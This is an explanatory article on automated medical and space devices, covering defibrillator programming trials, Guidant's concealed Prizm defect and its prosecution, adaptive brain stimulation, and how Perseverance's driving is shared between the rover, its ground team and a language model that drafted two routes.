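According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors used to favour low thresholds and short waits because they believed only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death. Moss and colleagues tested this belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who were at risk but had no known history of dangerous ventricular arrhythmias to one of three programmes. The table shows how long each programme waited before treating.

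| Group | Patients | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | 500 | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 486 | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, about 20% of the conventional group received inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not need it, compared with 4% of the high-rate group and 5% of the delayed group. Most of this therapy was pacing. More surprisingly, 34 patients died in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* gives the risk of death in the high-rate group as 0.45 times that in the conventional group. Deaths in the delayed group fell in between, and their difference from the conventional group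 could be due to chance.

With so few deaths, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and so is its cause. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues returned to the data in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because nobody had fully explained the benefit. One possible explanation is that the therapy itself does harm. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, arrhythmias of the upper chambers caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, and *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* links inappropriate shocks to a doubled risk of death. But sicker hearts race more often, so that link alone would not show that the shocks cause deaths. MADIT-RIT provides better evidence that the settings affect survival because it assigned patients to them at random, though it doesn't show how they do so.

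High thresholds miss some arrhythmias. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised doctors to wait for certainty and accepted that devices would systematically miss some important arrhythmias. The harm seems small for patients like those in the trial. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy, symptoms from untreated arrhythmias between 170 and 220 beats a minute were rare (1.9%), and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. But the registry had no comparison group.

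In a later trial, ADVANCE III, patients whose devices waited for 30 of 40 short intervals had fewer inappropriate shocks than those whose devices waited for 18 of 24, and they did not faint more often. MADIT-RIT had left out single-lead devices, which cannot compare the upper and lower chambers. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* examined these devices using data from another trial, OPTION. Counting only shocks at 200 beats per minute or more, instead of 170, significantly reduced the share of single-lead patients with an inappropriate shock but made no difference with two leads. This analysis was done after the fact, but the result makes sense because a device with fewer tests depends more on its rate threshold.

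An international expert statement from 2015 advises doctors to set defibrillators to treat heart rates from 185 to 200 beats a minute upward in patients who have never had a dangerous arrhythmia, after a wait of 6 to 12 seconds or 30 heartbeat intervals. A patient with a known tachycardia at 170 beats a minute needs a lower threshold. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, a Japanese registry study, describes a similar change after the MADIT-RIT trial. Doctors there had set the threshold at 150 to 170 beats a minute. They were later advised to set it at 170 and have the device either wait 60 seconds before treating or only record the rhythm.

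If the trial's rates held for 10,000 patients, switching from the conventional to the high-rate settings would spare about 1,600 of them inappropriate therapy and prevent about 340 deaths within a year and a half. A clinic with 50 such patients could expect fewer than two extra deaths under the conventional settings, too few for any doctor to notice. Whoever chooses the default settings therefore affects thousands of patients in a way that only a large trial can reveal. Manufacturers choose the factory settings, professional bodies recommend others, and the doctor who accepts or changes them has the final say. Many more patients have devices that doctors programmed before the trials than receive a new one each year, and those devices keep their old settings until someone changes them.

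### The Guidant Ventak Prizm 2 DR

Even with ideal settings, a defibrillator is useless if its shock does not reach the heart. In some Ventak Prizm 2 DR defibrillators made by the American company Guidant, the current could jump back to the device and cause a short circuit, a fault called arcing. The shock then failed and the device stopped working. Arcing happened when the device tried to deliver a shock, so routine check-ups could easily miss it.

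Guidant knew of the fault by April 2002. It changed its manufacturing process that month and again in November, but did not tell doctors or patients and kept selling the devices it had already made. Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues (2006), in *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation*, found that doctors implanted about 4,000 uncorrected devices after the first change. Guidant shipped some 1,300 of these from its own stock, and the rest were already with its sales force or in hospitals.

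Joshua Oukrop, a student with an inherited disease of the heart muscle, received his Prizm in October 2001. The device passed 12 check-ups, but in March 2005, aged 21, he died while mountain-biking on holiday in Utah. Guidant examined the device and found that it had short-circuited while trying to deliver a shock. Oukrop's cardiologist, Maron (2006), told a Senate committee in *Need for Reform in the Medical Device (Implantable Defibrillator) Industry* that four Guidant executives had met him and defended the decision to keep the fault private, although the company had by then recorded 25 other short circuits. Maron told them that staying silent would be "the biggest mistake you could ever make". The *New York Times* published the story in May 2005, and Guidant recalled the device in June.

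Guidant's defence was that an operation to replace a device carried more risk than leaving it in place. This argument had some merit, since the known failures amounted to about one in a thousand among the estimated 24,000 people with the model, and replacement can cause infections and other complications. Myerburg and colleagues also cite a survey in which up to 30% of heart rhythm specialists would recommend replacement at a failure rate of one in 10,000, so Guidant had reason to expect more operations than the risk justified. But the known failures were probably an undercount, because no system ensured that manufacturers got devices back from patients who had died. More importantly, the argument does not apply to the 4,000 devices still on the shelf, which could have been replaced without an operation.

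Engineers made most of these decisions, with little input from doctors. The company's rules called for a public warning if a device failed more often than predicted, and the Prizm did not fail that often. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that such statistics should never outweigh a preventable risk of death. Guidant had commissioned the panel, which did not check whether the company's documents were complete. The panel's report states that Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as regulations required, but the later criminal case contradicts this.

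In February 2010, prosecutors charged that Guidant had falsely told the FDA in August 2003 that the changes to the Prizm did not affect its safety or effectiveness. In April, Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours: making a materially false statement about the Prizm and failing to notify the FDA of a correction to another model, the Contak Renewal (Justice Department, *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*). The judge at first rejected the plea deal because he thought the public interest in accountability required at least probation (IBJ, *Judge rejects Guidant’s defibrillator plea deal*). In January 2011, he sentenced the company to a fine of $253,962,251, forfeiture of $42,079,675 and three years of probation (Justice Department, *US v. Guidant LLC*). These penalties covered both models.

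The convictions were for misleading the regulator and failing to notify it, not for Oukrop's death. The only defendant was Guidant, which Boston Scientific had bought in 2006. Boston Scientific and its subsidiaries later paid $30 million to settle a civil suit over the sale of the old stock to hospitals for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme. James Allen, a patient, had started the suit under a law that rewards whistleblowers, and received $2.25 million, according to the Justice Department's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million*. The settlement did not determine liability.

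### Brain stimulation that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through leads in the brain to relieve the slowness, stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. The pulses usually stay at the same strength all day, but a patient's needs change because the drugs that most patients also take wear off after a few hours. Too little treatment brings the symptoms back, and too much can cause involuntary movements called dyskinesia. Adaptive stimulation varies the strength automatically. Medtronic (2025) announced on 24 February 2025 that the FDA had approved its system, the first of its kind for Parkinson's disease.

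The device measures the *local field potential*, the combined electrical activity of many nerve cells near the lead. In people with Parkinson's disease, the activity between 8 and 30 cycles a second tends to be strong when symptoms are bad and weaker when drugs or stimulation are working. The doctor finds the patient's strongest peak in this range, and the device tracks the power in a narrow band around it. In Medtronic's ADAPT-PD trial, 84% of patients had a usable signal (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024, *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*).

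The doctor then sets two limits on stimulation and, in the slower of the two modes, two thresholds for the brain signal. The upper limit is the most current the patient can take off drugs before side effects appear, say 3 milliamps. The lower limit is the least current that controls the symptoms when the patient is on drugs, say 2 milliamps. To set the thresholds, the doctor stimulates at 2 milliamps with the patient off drugs again and measures the signal for 30 seconds. This gives the upper threshold, the level at which the patient needs more stimulation. The doctor repeats the measurement at 3 milliamps to get the lower threshold.

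At home, the device raises the stimulation when the signal is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the signal is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. By default, the stimulation takes 2.5 minutes to go up and 5 minutes to go down, so it follows the rise and fall of the drugs. The single-threshold mode moves between the two stimulation limits in 250 milliseconds to cut short bursts of the signal. If the signal on one side of the brain crosses the threshold, this mode adjusts stimulation on both sides.

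In earlier experiments, the stimulation could fall to zero, and some patients' symptoms returned. ADAPT-PD therefore set the lower limit at the least stimulation that still worked for each patient. The device can also mistake the electrical effects of movement or the heartbeat for the brain signal. Averaging and short waiting times filter out much of this interference, but not all. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients on the commercial system, it caused some wrong adjustments. Six of the patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

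### What ADAPT-PD found

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 patients in the United States, Canada and Europe, all already doing well on constant stimulation. Doctors spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive settings. Patients who tolerated both modes then tried each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which, and those who tolerated only one tried that one. Patients kept diaries of their good "on" time, the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia.

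The modest goal was for at least half of the patients to do about as well on adaptive stimulation as on constant stimulation. Patients met this standard if they lost less than two hours of good time a day, a limit the researchers set after the fact. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of the 40 patients in the slower mode and 79% of the 35 in the faster mode met it. The faster mode used 15% less electrical energy than constant stimulation. All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved during the adjustment phase, and the devices caused no serious harm.

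Bronte-Stewart, a neurologist at Stanford who presented the results, reported that patients gained an average of 1.4 hours of good time a day in the slower mode and 0.6 in the faster one. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The standard deviation of that gain was 3 hours, so some patients must have lost good time. Patients knew when they had changed from constant to adaptive stimulation, so their hopes for the new treatment may have influenced what they recorded in their diaries.

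Of the 45 patients who completed the comparison, 44 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation, but they were only about two-thirds of the 68 who enrolled. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, points out that a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because their signal was too weak or they did not tolerate the treatment, and that only 30 of the 68 tolerated both modes. The trial therefore supports adaptive stimulation as a safe option for selected patients, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical patient would do better with it.

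### Shocks that patients feel and adjustments that they may not

Patients who are awake often compare a defibrillator shock to a kick in the chest. They know the device has acted and can call the clinic, which can check the stored recording to see whether the shock was appropriate. A brain stimulator may change its output many times a day, and when it works well the patient notices only steadier movement. Some patients feel tingling when the strength changes quickly, but the doctor adjusts the settings to avoid this. When the tingling stops, patients lose a sensation that might have warned them of a wrong adjustment.

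Patients in ADAPT-PD could override the stimulator by pausing the adaptation at any time and returning to their old constant settings. This is more control than a defibrillator offers, but it depends on patients noticing that something is wrong. A change in mood or judgement is much harder to notice than a returning tremor.

Such changes can happen with constant stimulation too. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch patient whom stimulation had made manic. The stimulation relieved his severe Parkinson's disease, but he could no longer manage his own affairs. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but of sound mind, and in that state he chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Klaming and Haselager discussed the responsibility of patients like him in *Did My Brain Implant Make Me Do It?* (2013).

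Suppose a patient under stimulation gambles away the family's savings. The patient arguably deserves less blame, or none, because the device changed the judgement that would normally have stopped the gambling. A common reply is that the patient agreed to the treatment and knew the risks, much as Hart's sea captain chose to drink. But the captain knew what drink did to him and had no medical need of it. A patient who consents to treatment for tremor has hardly consented to gambling, and may have lost the insight needed to notice the change. The reply is stronger if the patient had gambled under stimulation before and, while thinking clearly, refused to have the device adjusted.

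Another argument is that the doctor who set the limits is responsible, because the device stayed within them and the doctor had a duty to warn the patient and family and to ask about behaviour at follow-up visits. But the doctor tests the limits mainly by watching movement and immediate side effects over a day or two, and a change in behaviour may take weeks to appear. If the doctor gave the warnings and asked the questions, it seems wrong to blame them for a rare effect. The manufacturer might then be responsible if it knew of the effect and kept quiet, as Guidant did about the fault in its device.

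Adaptive stimulation makes such disputes harder to settle. With constant stimulation, everyone knows how strong the pulses were at the time of the act. The Medtronic device in the trial stored its record in ten-minute averages, which are too coarse to show the rapid changes of the single-threshold mode. It kept the record for up to 60 days, so a complaint might easily arrive after the record has gone. Even a perfect record would show only what the device did, not whether the patient could have acted otherwise. ADAPT-PD offers little help because it mainly measured movement, speech, sleep and quality of life. There is no good evidence yet on whether adaptive stimulation changes behaviour more or less often than constant stimulation.

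### Switching off a defibrillator near death

A defibrillator can keep treating a patient who is dying of something else. Heart rhythms often become unstable in the last hours of life, and the device may respond with repeated shocks. In a study published in 2004, Goldstein and colleagues interviewed the relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. Eight patients had received shocks in their last minutes. Only 27 of the families recalled a discussion about switching the device off.

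A doctor or technician can turn off the shocks with a programmer in a few minutes, without surgery. Some doctors and patients object that this amounts to killing, because a life-saving device that has been part of the body for years differs from a drug that the patient can stop taking. The Heart Rhythm Society's 2010 consensus statement rejects this view because a patient may refuse any treatment, including one already started, and because the underlying disease causes the death. Switching off the shocks also has no effect on the patient unless a dangerous arrhythmia occurs.

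That last reply does not hold for pacing. A pacemaker-dependent patient can die within minutes of the pacing being switched off, and many doctors who would readily turn off shocks hesitate to turn off pacing. The consensus statement treats both as refusals of treatment, though it allows a doctor who objects to hand the task to a colleague. In practice the choice seldom arises, because the programming device can turn off the shocks and leave the pacing on. Pacing is painless and rarely prolongs dying by much.

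A more practical objection is that raising the subject takes away hope, or that it is too early. Doctors can reply that the decision is reversible and that they can describe the option before the implant, when the patient is well enough to think about it. If they say nothing, the shocks stay on by default. By the time the shocks start, the patient may be unable to speak, and a relative has to decide in a hurry.

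A magnet provides a cruder override for that emergency. On most defibrillators, taping it to the skin over the device suspends the shocks until someone removes it. In 2005, Guidant recalled its Renewal 3 and 4 models because the magnetic switch could stick, which might leave a patient without shocks they still wanted.

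## Perseverance on Mars: how driving is shared between rover and ground team

Perseverance, a NASA rover with six wheels and a robotic arm, landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 to collect rock samples that a later mission may bring to Earth. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built the rover and operates it for NASA. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). The new record was 45.22 kilometres, driven over five and a half years, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

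No one can steer the rover live. Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*), and a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. If a driver saw a rock in a picture and ordered the rover to brake, the order would arrive about 25 minutes after the rover sent the picture.

The ground team sends Perseverance a whole day's work at once, because waiting for a picture after each short move would take too long. On its longest day of driving, in June 2025, the rover covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025)). With a 25-minute wait after each move, it could have made only about ten moves in that time. In practice it would have made fewer, because it sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead only a few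 times a day.

### One planning cycle

Each day's plan is part of longer-term plans. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) describes a strategic plan with milestones for the next two or three months and a more detailed plan for the next three to five sols (Martian days, about 40 minutes longer than Earth days). The tactical plan usually covers a single sol and has to define every activity exactly.

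The tactical cycle begins when the rover's latest data arrive. Engineers check its condition, and scientists propose observations, such as a photograph of a particular rock from a particular angle. The engineers run simulations to see how many of these the rover can fit in, and everyone looks at the results on a shared timeline. The scientists usually want more than the time and power allow, so they have to bargain with the engineers and with each other, for instance when a geologist and a specialist in traces of ancient life want the same hour.

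The rover planners, the engineers who drive the rover and move its arm, work out the route. People draw the long-distance routes by hand from orbital images, except for two drives in December 2025 for which a language model drafted the route. For the next drive, the planners study the rover's pictures and set limits. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024) lists these limits as no-go zones, a maximum wheel slip, a time limit, and limits on the suspension angles and motor currents.

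Once the team agrees on a plan that is safe for the rover, engineers translate it into commands, which they check and send. The rover carries them out, normally with only small deviations, and the results come back hours later to start the next cycle. In Sheridan's terms, the supervisors plan and program before the drive and monitor after it. They cannot override a drive that is going wrong, so only a limit set beforehand can stop it in time.

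### Driving modes

The simplest drive is a list of fixed commands, such as "forward ten metres, turn left, forward five". The rover can estimate how far it has gone by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip on sand. *Visual odometry* corrects for this. The rover photographs the ground, moves a short way, photographs it again and calculates its real movement from the shift of rocks and other features between the pictures. If the wheels turn far enough to cover one metre but the rover moves only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60%. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance has used visual odometry for more than 99% of its driving.

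Visual odometry measures movement but does not detect obstacles. For that, the rover has to build a map of the ground ahead, and the planners choose what it may do with the map. These are the modes and the distances driven in each up to 11 December 2025, out of about 42.3 kilometres:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any hazard map it has made | 9.9 km | 23.4% |
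| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops if an obstacle is in the way | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| Avoid keep-out zones | Avoids only the zones that planners have marked | 0 km | 0% |
| Avoid all | Finds its own way round obstacles and marked zones | 31.9 km | 75.3% |

Planners hardly ever use the guarded mode, perhaps because a rover that can detect an obstacle might as well drive round it. The "avoid all" mode is only a little faster than the unguarded one, at about 93 metres an hour against 82, but its main advantage is range. The longest distance driven in one sol is 403 metres in "avoid all" and 93 metres unguarded, probably because planners can only draw a safe unguarded path across ground they can see clearly in the latest pictures.

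The older twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, also had eight combinations of settings for mapping, path choice and visual odometry, according to *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (2025), but their computers were slow. Perseverance has a second main computer with a special image-processing chip, so it can map the ground and plan while its wheels are turning. Vandi Verma, one of its drivers, calls this "thinking while driving" in JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*.

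### How the rover chooses a path

The planning software is called Enhanced Navigation, or ENav. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes its main steps. A pair of cameras photographs the ground from two slightly different positions, and the software calculates distances from the differences between the images. It turns the distances into a height map, a grid with one height for each square of ground. ENav then generates many possible paths towards the goal and sorts them with the most promising first.

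The sorting uses rough estimates, so the best-ranked paths must pass a stricter test, the Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). The software cannot predict exactly where each wheel will roll. It therefore takes the highest and lowest ground that each wheel might touch and calculates the worst result for the whole vehicle, as *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains. Suppose the rover's belly is 60 centimetres above the bottom of its wheels and a rock 45 centimetres high lies between the wheels. On flat ground, the belly clears the rock by 15 centimetres. If the wheels could all drop into hollows 20 centimetres deep, the worst-case clearance is 60 − 20 − 45 = −5 centimetres, and the path fails, even though the wheels might well miss the hollows.

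The check therefore rejects some safe paths to avoid accepting a dangerous one. If all the best-ranked paths fail, ACE has to work through the rest of the list, which takes more time. Several research groups have tried to train software to rank the paths better while leaving the clearance check in place.

When a path passes, the rover drives part of it, photographs the ground again and repeats the process. ENav looks up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. For the last commissioning test, on sol 122, the team put the goal behind a rock about 30 metres away so that a straight drive would fail. *MLNav* (2022) reports that the rover found its way round the rock.

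A drive ends early if the rover finds no safe path or exceeds one of the planners' limits. It also ends if visual odometry fails too often, because the rover then cannot detect whether it is moving. The rover stops and waits for the next commands, usually for the rest of the sol. Some of these stops are false alarms. After a steep climb in 2024, Perseverance's steering motors kept reporting faults on easy ground. Maimone and colleagues traced this to new settings meant to prevent a different fault, and the team had to change the settings again. Pacemaker engineers had a similar problem when one automatic function interfered with another.

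Uncertainty about position also limits autonomous driving. Small errors in visual odometry add up, and a rover that is wrong about its position cannot reliably avoid keep-out zones. The longest autonomous drive without a person checking the position was 699.9 metres over three days (Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*). In February 2026 Perseverance began to locate itself by matching its pictures with an orbital map. It does this on a commercial processor that originally served the mission's helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 faulty cells in its memory. The software avoids those cells and accepts a position only when two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. In the first full use, one run failed, the next two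 matched, and the rover corrected its position without help from Earth.

### What "90% autonomous" counts

Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, say that Perseverance has driven about 90% of its distance autonomously. The figure has been stable for years. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, reported 88% for the first 17.7 kilometres, and Maimone and colleagues report over 90% for the 42.3 kilometres up to December 2025. But the distances for each driving mode in the same 2026 paper show that the rover chose its own route for only 75% of the total distance.

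The wording of the 2023 paper suggests that it counts driving as autonomous whenever the rover maps the ground for hazards, even if the rover ignores the map and follows a path from Earth. The paper describes the navigation system as "used to evaluate" 88% of the distance, and collectSPACE likewise reports that the system assessed the terrain ahead for more than 90%. Planners can choose to have the rover map the ground without using the map, and Maimone and colleagues chart such driving in a category of its own. Including it would make the numbers fit. Ninety percent of 42.3 kilometres is about 38 kilometres, of which the rover drove 32 in the guarded and "avoid all" modes. The other 6 would be unguarded driving with the mapping switched on. The paper doesn't spell this out, but no other reading seems to reconcile its two figures.

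So "90% autonomous" most likely means that the rover examined 90% of the ground it crossed. 75% is the better number for a claim about who chose the path. Even that is much higher than the figures for earlier rovers. Opportunity's system evaluated only 2.4 kilometres in 14 years, or about 5% of its total distance, and Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012 and is still driving.

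Distance is also a generous measure of autonomy, because long drives between places of interest count the most. In March 2022 the team began a month-long drive of about 5 kilometres to an ancient river delta, prioritising autonomous driving and doing little science (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). A drive like that adds a lot to the percentage, while the final few metres to a rock add almost nothing, even though a mistake in position there could ruin the observation.

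People also choose terrain where the software will do well. Early in the mission, they sent Perseverance round a rugged area called Séítah instead of directly across it. The detour was twice as long, but they expected it to be quicker because the rover could drive itself there. Lamarre and Kelly point out that the planners were confident because of earlier autonomous drives on similar ground. Part of the rover's high score therefore reflects good human judgement about where to send it.

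### Soft sand and recovery

ENav detects hazards by their shape, but loose sand can be smooth, and a height map does not show whether it will hold a wheel. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) lists wheel slip and how much the soil gives among the things height maps do not capture. The two worst driving accidents on Mars happened in soft ground.

In April 2005 Opportunity was crossing a plain of sand ripples on fixed commands, without visual odometry. Its wheels sank into a ripple about 30 centimetres high and kept turning because the wheel count indicated normal progress. Engineers at JPL tested ways to escape using a test rover in a bed of similar material. They then sent Opportunity short moves and studied the pictures after each one. The wheels turned far enough to cover about 190 metres on firm ground, but the rover moved about one metre. The recovery took 39 sols, according to Ono and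 colleagues. Afterwards the team had Opportunity check regularly for slip so it would stop before digging itself in.

In 2009 Spirit broke through a thin crust into loose sand. It was already dragging a front wheel that had failed three years before. The team tried for months to free it, and a second wheel stopped working during the attempt. In January 2010 NASA gave up and declared Spirit a stationary science station. The rover could no longer move to a slope that tilted its solar panels towards the winter sun, and it sent its last signal that March.

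Autonomous path planning would probably not have prevented either accident, because neither the ripple nor the crust looked like an obstacle. Slip checks would have limited the damage to Opportunity, but they detect a problem only after it has begun. People still have to work out how to free a stuck rover, as Ono and colleagues stress, because current rovers follow models that engineers prepared in advance and do not learn how a new kind of soil behaves.

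People misjudge soil too. In 2014 Curiosity's drivers sent it across a field of ripples called Hidden Valley, where it slipped much more than on earlier ripples. They took a few sols to bring it back out and decided to avoid large ripple fields. Ten years later, Perseverance's team expected an easy climb up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees because the ground resembled soil that both rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser, and drives kept ending in slip faults, even after the planners raised the slip limit above 50%. They eventually noticed rocks poking out on the northern side, guessed that the footing would be better there, and got the rover across by driving it sideways to the slope and backwards. At another site, where slip passed 94%, the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to see.

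The planners can also switch off a protection when it hinders driving. In late 2024 Perseverance reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track, and the drives on two sols stopped early. For the next drive, on sol 1347, the planners disabled the rule that stops the rover after repeated failures, and required one successful measurement every 20 metres instead. They had two good reasons to allow this despite what had happened to Opportunity, and the rover could not have weighed either by itself. According to the design specifications, it could still free itself after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it, and the ground had been firm on the previous drives. Visual odometry went on failing for 26 metres, then recovered as the rover reached more varied ground.

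### The arm and the choice of targets

Driving is the rover's most autonomous physical task. Before the arm moves, people on Earth use detailed models to check that it will not hit the ground or the rover, because it works in tight spaces and touches things, and a collision could end the mission's sampling. The rover can drill a core, move it inside and seal it in a tube within a single command cycle, but only after people have chosen the rock and checked the movements. Even so, the first sampling attempt collected no sample because the rock crumbled to powder.

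Engineers sometimes have to improvise. In February 2025, scientists wanted to examine the cuttings around a fresh drill hole with SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm. SHERLOC's focusing mechanism had failed, so it now stays in focus only within about half a millimetre. The cuttings lay in a steep cone, so the engineers had the rover press it flat with a plate designed to sense contact with the ground.

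The rover has more freedom in choosing what to measure. A program called AEGIS let the earlier rover Opportunity pick out and photograph rocks on long drives. On Curiosity and Perseverance, AEGIS searches pictures for promising rocks and points a laser instrument at them without waiting for instructions from Earth. Scientists specify beforehand what kinds of rock they prefer. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) fairly points out that such software selects targets according to people's preferences but does not set the mission's objectives or explain the geology.

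PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, measures the chemistry of a rock at thousands of points. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common scan of 2,337 points, measured for 10 seconds each, which takes about 10 hours overnight. A longer measurement is more precise, but another 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours. Operators cannot know in advance which grains will be interesting, so the instrument selects up to 45 points for the extra time.

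It does so with rules that the science team wrote. The software reduces each X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, which form a vector ψ, and compares them with a reference pattern w. If

(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β,

where β is a threshold chosen by the team, the two patterns are similar enough and the instrument measures the point again for 30 seconds. The total rises from 10 seconds to 40. Precision improves with the square root of the time, so the signal becomes √(40/10) = 2 times as clear against the noise.

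The team tests new rules on Earth with old data from Mars, and the simulation chooses exactly the same points as the instrument did. Before sending a rule, scientists can therefore see how it would have behaved on every rock measured so far, but they cannot predict what it will miss on the next one. A mineral that matches none of the rules gets 10 seconds like everything else, even if it is the most interesting thing in the rock.

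### How operators convey what they want

A team can write a PIXL rule that favors certain minerals, but most of what it wants is harder to write down. Chan and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of them also on Perseverance, about how planners convey their intentions to each other. The researchers hoped the findings would help people design rovers that make more of their own plans.

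The interviewees talked mostly about dealing with people. About 40% of the quotations the researchers sorted concerned helping scientists and engineers work together. One interviewee said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication". Others described listening to four online meetings at once, or proposing a compromise before an argument could start. The missions created some of the coordinating roles months after operations began, when the need became obvious.

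Intentions also changed during planning. The scientists worked out what they wanted over many rounds, as they learned what each observation would require. Suppose a scientist asks for a detailed picture of a rock and there is too little power. An engineer who knows the picture is for deciding where to drill tomorrow can suggest a smaller one that is enough for that decision. A rover that received only the command for the picture would have to either take it or skip it.

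Seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles, so they could be expected to think coordination important, and the study did not test any planning software. Still, it identifies a real difficulty for more autonomous rovers. The team would have to state its reasons and priorities before the rover meets the situation where they matter, but team members now often discover these by talking.

### Who answers for a lost rover

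If Perseverance were lost, NASA would lose a machine that cost about $2.7 billion, including its first Martian year of work, and scientists would lose data and perhaps the samples still on board. But nobody would be injured, and no family would sue. Because the agency that accepts the risk also bears most of the loss, its planners can disable a protection for a day if the drive seems worth it. A doctor who did the same with a defibrillator would be risking a patient's life and would need the patient's consent.

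Role responsibility is divided roughly like the planning. Scientists answer for the choice of targets, rover planners for the path, the limits and the commands, and systems engineers for the health of the vehicle. A tactical uplink lead assembles the day's plan. On the Spirit and Opportunity missions, the team reviewed the finished commands at an approval meeting, and the mission manager gave final permission to send them. The project manager is above all of them, and the project falls under NASA and JPL, which the California Institute of Technology runs under contract.

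A harmful command would therefore have passed several people who could have caught it. That makes an error less likely to reach Mars, but it makes it harder to say whose error it was.

The last safeguard is *fault protection*, software that stops an activity when something is wrong and keeps the rover in a safe state until the ground team responds. It is a fallback mode, like a pacemaker's Safety Mode. People answer for it too, because engineers wrote it and planners adjust its limits.

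When a mission is lost, NASA's mishap rules require an investigation. Damage of $2 million or more puts an accident in the most serious class, for which NASA appoints a board. The board looks for the immediate cause and for deeper ones in design, management and procedure, then recommends changes to prevent a repeat. Any discipline is handled separately, on the reasoning that engineers will speak more openly about a mistake if their answers can't be used to punish them.

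The rules count a mission as a failure if it did not meet its minimum goals. Spirit was planned to last 90 sols and got stuck after more than five years, so its mission was a success by that standard. The team took a normal risk of exploration when it drove an old and damaged rover where it did.

Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter that NASA lost in November 2006 after ten years in space, is a better example of how the agency deals with human error. Five months earlier, engineers had sent an update that wrote data to the wrong place in the orbiter's memory. The error had no visible effect until a routine command to move the solar panels set off a series of alarms. The orbiter then turned to an angle that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and within hours the orbiter had no power. Its safety response, which did not check whether the new position was safe from heat,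 contributed to the harm, as the fallback in the Accolade pacemakers did.

NASA's internal review board reported in 2007 that the operations team had followed procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. That clears the engineers of breaking the rules and puts the responsibility on the organisation that wrote them. The conclusion is plausible, but NASA set up the board itself. Guidant's panel had a similar weakness, and a criminal case later contradicted part of its report. Findings about a lost spacecraft are much less likely to be tested from outside in that way, because there is no injured party to bring a lawsuit.

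## The Mars drives planned by a language model in December 2025

On 8 December 2025 Perseverance drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater, and two days later it drove another 246 metres in two and a half hours, at about its usual speed. A language model had drafted most of the route for both drives, a job that people had done for every Mars rover since 1997. The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and it can analyse pictures as well as text. JPL, which led the test, calls these the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence.

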